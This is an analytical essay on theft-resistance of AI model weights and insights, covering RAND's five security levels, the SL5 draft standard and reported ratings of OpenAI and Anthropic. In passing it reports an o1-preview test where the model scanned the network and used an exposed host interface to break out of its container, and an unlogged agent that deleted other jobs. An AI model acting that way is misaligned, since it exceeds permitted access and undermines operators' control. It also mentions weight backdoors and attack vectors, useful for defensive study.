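# Security at smaller AI developers, and the argument that safety work costs a nation its lead in AI

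## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Companies that train advanced AI models have to protect both the trained models and the knowledge of how to train them from theft. People in the United States disagree about how well the companies do this, and about what the country would give up by improving security. Some in the industry say the country cannot spare the time, because China would use it to catch up. On 9 June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) printed a reply to that argument from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, along with an unflattering account of the companies' security.

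GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm, founded in 2021 to write reports and brief officials on AI safety. Jeremie Harris was its chief executive and his brother Edouard its head of technology. A third founder, Mark Beall, told VentureBeat's reporter for *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that he had led AI policy at the US Department of Defense. In November 2022 the State Department commissioned the firm to study AI risks. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people, including officials in three countries, cloud providers, security specialists and contacts at the AI companies. In a Gladstone AI release, Edouard Harris said the founders were somewhat sceptical about regulating the industry until the insiders changed the founders'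 minds. The State Department told a newspaper that Gladstone's work was one of many sources it might consult.

For the newspaper, the brothers drew on meetings with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading developers. They described staff who worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks, and people who ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider told them about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling his lab's own had appeared. The Harrises were reasonably baffled by this, since a government that steals a model has no need to enter it in a public ranking. But if theft leaves no public trace, outsiders will struggle to confirm it or rule it out.

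### Two claims that can come apart

Edouard Harris then made two claims. The claim about size is that security is "far lower" at smaller AI labs than at hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large fleets of data centres, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The claim about the lead is a reply to people who would rather not take time over safety and security "because then the Chinese will catch up". Harris called that an illusion, saying the United States had no lead to protect because thieves were routinely taking what its companies developed.

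Neither claim came with evidence that a reader could check. Gladstone declined to tie any problem to a particular lab because it wanted to protect its sources, which is a fair reason but leaves no way to compare companies. It gave no figures by company and described no particular theft. The newspaper's list of places where Gladstone had met insiders includes no small developer by name. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply.

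The claim about size has a named source, the lawyer John Carlin. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), published three months earlier, he said that at some of the smaller companies he had counselled, people "just haven't thought about it at all". The article contrasted the new AI start-ups with Google and Microsoft, which had paid for counter-espionage programmes for years. Carlin's remark is one adviser's impression of some companies, so it makes the claim plausible but doesn't measure how common the problem is.

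"Far lower" is also a comparison, and a comparison does not show whether a company could stop a serious thief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that the leading labs measured their security against "random tech startups" when they should have measured it against national defence projects. The research organisation RAND (2024) provides an absolute scale of five security levels, each defined by the class of attacker it is meant to stop. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level.

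The claim about the lead has lasted longer. Harris and Harris (2025) restated it in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". They cited lab insiders, who are still anonymous, as saying that state-backed thieves had regularly stolen the weights of leading models, though they added that most American labs had since improved their security somewhat. They expect strict vetting and monitoring of staff to slow research, but deny that the delay would make the country lose an advantage it now has.

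Either claim could be true while the other is false. If small developers are easy to steal from but the companies with the best models guard them well, Harris is right about size, but the United States may still have a lead that delay would erode. If Google is as easy to steal from as a start-up, he is wrong about size, but the lead may still be an illusion. The argument he attacks has three premises, none of which concerns company size: safety and security work slows development, speed preserves a lead, and the lead is worth the added risk.

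### What a thief can take

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be there two years later. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a file. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that the file for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is terabytes in size.

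Someone who copies that file skips nearly all the expense of making it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the file. The owner can then neither restrict nor monitor what the thief does. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file".

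Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind the file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sort them by the stage at which they help:

- before and during training, such as a better architecture or a better way of cleaning data
- after training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training
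- when the model is in use, such as tricks that make it run faster or reason better

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A developer that learned a year's worth of a rival's insights could therefore hope to train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

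Almost anyone who can pay to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen insight is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it, but that thief can use it in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary who learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That adversary would have had no model to run but an advantage in building every later one.

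Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post, that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer trained it. He allows for an exception when a company has trained a model on its own internal documents, because whoever steals the weights can then ask the model for the company's secrets.

Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Some of the most valuable are simple enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call.

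### Security and safety

Harris spoke of "safety and security" together, as many people do. Security means protecting models, code and data from theft, tampering and sabotage. Safety means keeping a model from causing harm, whether through misuse or through its own behaviour. Either can fail without the other. A spy can copy the weight file of a well-behaved model, and a paying customer can get a model to help him make a weapon without stealing anything.

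Some failures involve both safety and security. Harris and Harris recount a test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a container, a sealed-off software environment on a larger computer. Because of a bug, the container did not start. The model ran a network scan to find out why and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake on the host machine. It used that interface to start a new container, set up to print the text. Nobody had told the model to leave its test environment, and that behaviour is a matter for safety research. The exposed interface was an ordinary security hole that a human intruder could also have used after finding it.

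Safety also depends on security. Developers guard against misuse largely by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring its users. A thief who has the weights escapes the monitoring immediately and can start removing the refusals. Tampering is worse still. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that his greatest fear was an American system with a Chinese or Russian back door in its weights, put there by someone with access to the training data.

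Even so, the difference between security and safety matters when weighing the claim about the lead. If theft erases an American lead, better security could restore it, which would make up for some of the time spent on security. Testing whether a model will help with a weapon does not prevent theft, so the case for that testing has to rest on the harm it prevents, or on there being no lead to lose through the delay. Routine theft is therefore a much more direct argument for security than for safety, and Harris's remark conflates the two.

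### What counts as a smaller developer

Developers differ in wealth, in headcount and in whether they own the buildings where their models run, and these do not line up neatly.

The hyperscalers own their data centres. Google trains frontier models in its data centres and rents out space in them to others, while Microsoft and Amazon also run cloud businesses and develop their own models. Meta resembles them, but it runs its very large data centres mainly for its own use.

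OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models too, but they grew using hyperscalers' money and computers. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* names Microsoft as OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, lists roughly $637 billion in computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. One of the suppliers, SpaceXAI, also develops rival models.

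Independents such as the French company Mistral train capable general-purpose models without a hyperscaler as their main backer. There are also many smaller start-ups, which may train a narrow model from scratch or adapt one that someone else has published. Carlin presumably had this sort of firm in mind.

Under the definition that goes with Harris's claim, every developer outside the hyperscalers is a smaller developer, including some with large revenues. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating profit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to end 2025 with annualised revenue of $20 billion. Companies with revenues in the tens of billions can pay for guards, auditors and encryption hardware, so if their security still falls short of Google's, the reason must be something other than a lack of money.

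It is unclear whether Harris meant to include OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Times introduced his remark by writing that the concern "extends beyond major AI labs", which suggests that he was thinking of firms below those two. But neither company is a hyperscaler, so his words taken literally include both. The difference matters because the literal reading concerns companies at the frontier, while the other mostly concerns companies behind it.

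The public record of leaks alone does not settle the matter. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. One model belonged to Meta and the other to Mistral.

### Whose lead

A lead is the time, in months, by which one party's best models are ahead of another's. If an American company finishes a model in January and the best Chinese model matches it in September, the lead is eight months. The figure depends on the test used to compare the models and on whether unreleased models count.

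Harris and colleagues used a related measure in *Defense in Depth*, the "breakout timeline", which is how long an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Their example was a set of rules designed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4. The measure covers only training from scratch, so the 18 months do not apply to somebody who steals the finished model.

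A company's lead and a nation's lead are different quantities, although people who argue about the race often treat them as the same. In a hypothetical case, American company A is two months ahead of American company B and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and all three advance at the same steady pace. If A stops for three months to fix its security, it goes from two months ahead of B to one month behind. The national lead shrinks only from eight months to six, because B has kept going and is now the leading American developer. A's pause alone cannot reduce the national lead by more than those two months, however long it lasts. An executive at A who says that a pause would be ruinous may therefore be right about the company but wrong about the United States. If both companies stop for three months, the national lead falls to five months.

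If Chinese spies exploit B's weaker security to copy its newest weights while A and B are both working at full speed, the national lead drops immediately from eight months to two, though the gap between A and B does not change. Stealing from a start-up whose models were a year behind A's would gain them no ground, unless the start-up had an insight that the Chinese developer lacked. The claim about size therefore matters to the national lead mainly for smaller developers at or near the frontier, especially OpenAI and Anthropic.

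## RAND's scale for resistance to theft

Whether Chinese spies could copy the newest weights from a company like B depends on how good the spies are and how badly their government wants the file. RAND's scale accounts for this by specifying an attacker, then listing what it would take to stop that attacker. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security.

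### Ways in

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines, for example through a flaw that nobody has patched
- stealing or guessing staff credentials
- undermining the system that controls access, for example through a back door in an encryption product
- going round that system, perhaps by finding a forgotten and less secure copy of the weights
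- attacks specific to AI, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the target's model
- getting at protected data or networks, for example by tapping a line or reading the faint signals that equipment gives off
- reaching the machines physically, by anything from a planted USB device to a military takeover
- corrupting the software, equipment or services that the company buys
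- bribing or blackmailing staff, or getting a spy hired

Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. The list includes a few others because several experts said that states had used them, although there was no public evidence. Some of the tools are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

One weakness is usually enough to compromise a company, and spending on one category does not make up for neglecting another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its model to an engineer who takes a bribe.

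### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes, based on the resources behind them. The last column below gives their estimates for one attack, exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning stack (the software a company uses to train and run its models).

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Chance of success with a flaw in the machine-learning stack |
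|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 20–40% |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | 60–80% |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people from various professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | 60–80% |
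| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Over 80% |

An insider may have almost no budget or hacking skill but already has access. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment.

The classes describe operations, so one government can run operations in more than one class. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. A start-up two years behind the frontier might therefore interest Chinese intelligence but never face an OC5 attack.

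The attack in the table works only if the target has such a flaw and the attacker can exploit it and is willing to commit the resources and take the risk. Nevo and colleagues combined the experts' judgements into a score from 1 to 5, with each point covering a band of 20 percentage points. The "over 80%" for the most capable state is the chance that the flaw takes the attackers a useful step towards the weights, not the chance that they obtain them. The assumed victim is also an average technology company with only the most common protections, so the chance should be lower against a better-protected developer.

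Each figure covers a single operation, but a company may face many. If ten amateurs try independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The scores are also more than two years old. Nevo and colleagues noted that the nature of this attack could change very quickly. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warned that AI models would increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If so, the estimate for amateurs is probably the most out of date.

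Of the 38 attacks on the list, amateurs have at least a 40% chance of succeeding with only three: exploiting software that the company forgot to update, tricking its staff, and using credentials that somebody left exposed. The most capable states have more than an 80% chance with 20. Nine attacks, including getting a spy hired, are unlikely to work for anyone below the two state classes, though Nevo and colleagues count eight.

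### What each level requires

The five security levels match the five attacker classes by number, so SL3 is for OC3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues first assigned each defence to the level of the weakest class that scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Opportunistic professionals (OC2) scored 2 on exploiting flaws in the machine-learning stack, so defences against those flaws start at SL2. Classes below OC4 scored 1 on getting a spy hired, so defences against it can wait until SL4, where occasional tests of employees' integrity first appear. Nevo and colleagues then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds.

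| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; logs of who opened what; a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; compulsory outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
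| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

Nevo and colleagues say that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the kind of attacker that level is designed for, but only that a system at the fifth, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

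SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Gladstone's founders heard about staff who ran experiments on their laptops. If those laptops held a frontier model's weights, the company did not meet even SL2.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed on basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve. Public evidence will not easily settle this, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

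### What a start-up can buy and what takes years

A start-up can buy most of what SL1 requires. Cloud providers supply guarded data centres, and commercial products handle logins and network security. Nevo and colleagues advise companies at this stage not to write their own security tools, which would be more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them. A start-up can also buy most of what SL2 requires, such as hardware security keys, outside testers and bug bounty schemes. Applying these measures everywhere is the hard part, because an attacker needs only one place the company missed.

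SL3 depends more on people and habits. The company can hire an elite team to attack it, but it also has to give fewer staff access to the weights, rewrite the software they use to work with them, and watch for insiders. Nevo and colleagues thought frontier developers could carry out most of their urgent recommendations, including these, within about a year if they prioritized them. When the report came out, RAND said none of the measures was in wide use.

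At SL4, the company can no longer rely on ordinary software and general-purpose machines at the most critical points. It needs hardware that enforces the security rules there, which may mean changing how its data centres are set up. A start-up that rents its servers can't do that without the provider's cooperation.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, partly because several of the necessary products did not exist, and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies. Nevo and colleagues gave five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take to develop and install. Nevo has since proposed a national sprint to reach SL5. A developer that expects to need SL5 within a few years has to start on the measures that take longest while it is still finishing the lower levels.

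### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to identify those long jobs. It brings together data-centre operators, government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group plans to produce a roadmap and a technical standard. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

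Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. This version covers only requirements that take years to prepare. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but this does not mean that either company has endorsed the draft.

The design starts with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several sites, including a city office, as long as the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Every machine on the network, and every desk where someone uses it, has to be inside a Red Zone, a hardened space modelled on the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with shielding against electromagnetic leaks. It has no wireless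 devices, and has windows only where safety codes require them.

The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that work directly with them. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody may program interactively. AI systems run research experiments elsewhere on the network, where the rules are looser.

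A physical limit on outbound bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave an enclave each second, is meant to protect the weights if all other defenses fail. It works because the weight file is so large. If an enclave's outgoing line carries 10 kilobytes per second, a thief would need more than three years to send out one terabyte. The same line carries roughly 1,700 words a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers but far too little for a company with millions of customers. That may be why the experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

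Data too large for the line has to leave on encrypted physical media. To spread one training run over several enclaves, engineers might have to carry drives from one to another. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this could be done once a day for some kinds of training, but concede that training across several sites may be infeasible.

The draft standard also requires AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer that houses the chips. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fell short because they relied on that computer's main processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

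Staff fall into five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5. People in the lowest tier go through baseline checks. People in the highest tier are interviewed, as are their references, and they accept intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every desk on the network is inside a Red Zone, these rules, taken literally, would require ordinary researchers either to pass the strictest vetting or to work with an escort.

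Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Incoming data is their other large uncertainty. Under the draft, companies hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but current screening does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

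A company also cannot sell access to its models over the internet from an air-gapped network, and the draft covers only developing, training and using models in-house. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its own research, where a model's value lies increasingly in that research and less in sales. The largest developers may come to fit this description, but a start-up that depends on subscriptions would be unable to sell its only product.

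### A version of the scale for insights

A connection so slow that a terabyte would take three years to send could still send a one-page description of a training method in under a second. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to rework the scale for algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including drawing information out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and learning from people who have left the company.

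The SL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops has no equivalent for insights, since researchers need them to do their work. The experts thought that even amateurs could succeed with several of the attacks, such as using exposed credentials or a badly configured system. These attacks work mainly because of the company's own mistakes.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker, and the divisions become stricter from one level to the next:

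- At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments, each with a list of the people allowed in.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy who gets hired can reach only one of them.
- At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site.

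Compartmentalizing information prevents AI researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is how they often make progress. A firm of ten people also has little to compartmentalize.

ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden, and the constraints become noticeable at ISL3. Experts disagreed about whether protecting a given company's insights was worth the disruption caused by the strictest measures, though neither side generally denied that the measures were expensive or that they were needed.

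### Limits of the scale

RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", though companies and journalists now use the levels as if they were grades. A developer might reach the same protection by other means, or adopt every measure on a list but carry some out badly. In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND concluded that a working compliance regime needs capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The scale provides a rough draft of the security requirements but not the other elements.

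Nobody can properly rate a company's security from outside. The rater would have to know who has access to the weights, how many copies exist and whether the safeguards work in practice, and companies have good reasons not to publish those details. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected server could let a thief bypass an otherwise excellent system. A rating such as the one that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level is therefore an informed guess unless the rater has had access to this internal information. A single rating is also ambiguous, because a company may protect its weights to SL4 but its insights only to ISL2.

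The 2024 scale by Nevo and colleagues covers theft but not sabotage. A high rating would therefore not rule out the back door that the former Israeli operative feared, although Thiergart and colleagues do include tampering among the threats that SL5 should protect against.

The scale also assumes that a developer wants to keep its weights secret. Guarding the weights of a model that anyone can download achieves nothing, and RAND excludes such models. Several smaller developers publish some or all of their models, so weak protection for those weights is not evidence of carelessness. The scale still applies to their unreleased models, and the insight levels still apply to any methods they keep secret.

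## What is known about security at smaller developers and at hyperscalers

The newest ratings on RAND's scale put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. They come from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and, according to Daily Sabah, neither company immediately replied to its questions.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. She told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

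Accounts of the report differ slightly. Gupta and The Free Press Journal (2026) both write "at or below Level 3", which, read literally, could mean SL1. Protothema writes "slightly below", which fits better with Rosen's remark that the companies are not *fully* at SL3.

Both companies later responded to the Financial Times without disputing the rating. According to Protothema, OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would require more investment and joint work by companies and governments.

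The report came out two days after the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. Gupta writes that US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some of the standards protecting banks, communications and national security information. A foreign intelligence service would badly want the weights of a model with that ability, and might spend more to steal them. Since RAND's classes of attacker depend on how much a government is willing to spend on an operation, defences that were adequate for a 2024 model may no longer be adequate for such a model.

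The assessors had some room for judgement. RAND's original list for SL3 was a rough draft until August 2026, when RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned it into 262 specific controls against 31 attack vectors. One assessor might rate a company with 240 of these controls "at" SL3, while another might rate it "just below". Either way, the ratings mean that both companies can probably keep out ordinary criminals but probably not a determined Chinese operation.

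### Anthropic on its own gaps

Anthropic's own account mostly agrees with the newspaper's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has an appendix on how the company protects its weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says the company claims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. It says no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

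The standard behind these claims, ASL-3, comes from Anthropic's own policy, not from RAND's similarly named scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and that the standard proved feasible. By then, Anthropic had slightly relaxed the standard. On 14 May 2025, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where the standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

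AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety plans, suspects that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old wording. This is a guess, though the timing makes it a fair one. The blog also argues that an outsider who takes over an employee's account gets the employee's access, so a company that can't stop its own staff from copying the weights can't stop anyone who can hack its staff, which is a much larger group.

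SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims to defend against would seem to fall short of it. The gap might be small, because the insiders RAND had in mind need not be sophisticated. "Just below SL3" therefore seems about right for such a company.

The report lists ten controls on Anthropic's model weights. Two people have to approve any access to them, only approved programs can run on the relevant machines, and administrators of the cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave. RAND's 2024 list reserves the hardware-enforced version of this limit for SL4. These are serious measures, but the public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so an outsider can't tell whether, for example, the limit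 on outgoing data has a large exception.

Anthropic expects security to get harder because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defenders are. It also notes that as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

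The report also describes a security failure in April 2026. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to rud.is, Anthropic said the contractors did not reach customer data or the weights, which they would have needed to copy a model.

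A longer failure involved safety filters rather than theft. Anthropic uses these filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but from May 2025 until April 2026 they blocked nothing in the traffic from vendors whose workers rated the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the report. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The failure did not put model weights at risk, but a company that takes eleven months to notice a missing safeguard in one system might be slow to notice one in another.

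Anthropic's internal monitoring had gaps too. One employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an open-ended task to an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Some of the work passed to other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had vanished. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A human insider using the same unlogged route might have avoided deleting anything, and so might have gone unnoticed.

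All this is Anthropic's own account. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that oversees the company can ask for an outside review of the report but did not. thezvi still credits the company for revealing a good deal that it could have kept quiet. The report covers events only up to 15 July. Its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses.

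### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's security appears to have improved since Gladstone's founders talked to insiders. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes a policy called information tenting that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2024. Members of the team developing the model o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. This resembles the formal compartments that RAND researchers later recommended for protecting insights at their third level.

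OpenAI moved much of its technology onto systems with no internet connection, put fingerprint readers on some doors and blocked outgoing connections unless they were specifically approved. It hired a new head of information security from Palantir, a software company that works for the US government and its security services, and put a retired army general, Paul Nakasone, on its board to help oversee defence against cyberattacks. The work sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model and OpenAI accused it of distillation.

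Gladstone's 2025 report is less flattering. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers about two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal chat, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI told TIME that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they seemed outdated. Both accounts could be accurate, since the researcher had left and the company was changing quickly. Although the Harrises reported improvement, they still considered frontier labs' security completely inadequate against a state.

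### No rating for Google, Microsoft or Amazon

The ratings cover only one side of Harris's comparison, because no comparable public rating exists for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. "Far lower" would be a reasonable description of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most to the national lead, if all three hyperscalers were at SL4, but it would be false if the hyperscalers were also at SL3.

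The nearest thing to a security rating for Google is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which recommends a security level for each of several dangerous abilities a model might acquire. According to AI Lab Watch, the recommendations run from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, with SL4 reserved for models that can do AI research more or less without people. The blog found no details that made the plan credible, and Google DeepMind stresses that these are only recommendations. They also apply to future models, so they do not show which level the company meets today.

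AI Lab Watch compared this with the other companies' written standards. OpenAI's "High" standard seemed to the blog's author to be SL2 or slightly better, but its wording was too vague for anyone to check whether the company met it. Anthropic had promised to protect some later model from state-level thieves but had not specified how. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Google and Anthropic now recommend about the same level on paper.

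An earlier estimate covers more companies but names none. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were at about the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. She thought some very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4 and that others were still "at a much lower security point". Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies' security staff, so she is better placed than most to judge, but she presented the figures as her own estimate, not as public data.

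Thiergart's estimate roughly fits the December 2026 ratings, since a company that was finishing SL2 in the spring of 2025 could plausibly be close to SL3 eighteen months later. It also suggests that security at frontier developers varies widely, by perhaps two levels. Harris would be right if the most secure labs were inside hyperscalers and the least secure were independent. But Thiergart did not say which labs were which, and the one failure she described in the talk happened at Google.

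Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers implicitly covers Google DeepMind. Anthropic can't inspect a competitor's defences, and it has an interest in saying that everyone has the same problem. But Rosen and Thiergart also doubt that the companies they know could withstand a capable state. Even if Google's security is better than other developers', a capable state could probably still get in.

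AI Lab Watch points out that a developer has no accepted way to prove its security level, and its competitors have no way to check it.

### Leaks and break-ins at smaller firms

The broadest study of security at smaller AI firms was published in November 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, which used Forbes magazine's list of fifty leading private AI companies. Its researchers searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for passwords and keys that staff had left in their files by mistake. They included places that ordinary scans skip, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. Wiz found working passwords or keys from 65% of the companies it analysed. Some of the keys could have given access to private models or training data. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies reached no one or went unanswered.

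That last finding may be the most worrying, because it means many of these firms had nobody whose job was to read such a message. It fits the lawyer John Carlin's impression of some smaller companies. Exposed credentials are also among the few weaknesses that even amateurs can often exploit, so a firm that leaks them would struggle to meet the lowest level of RAND's scale.

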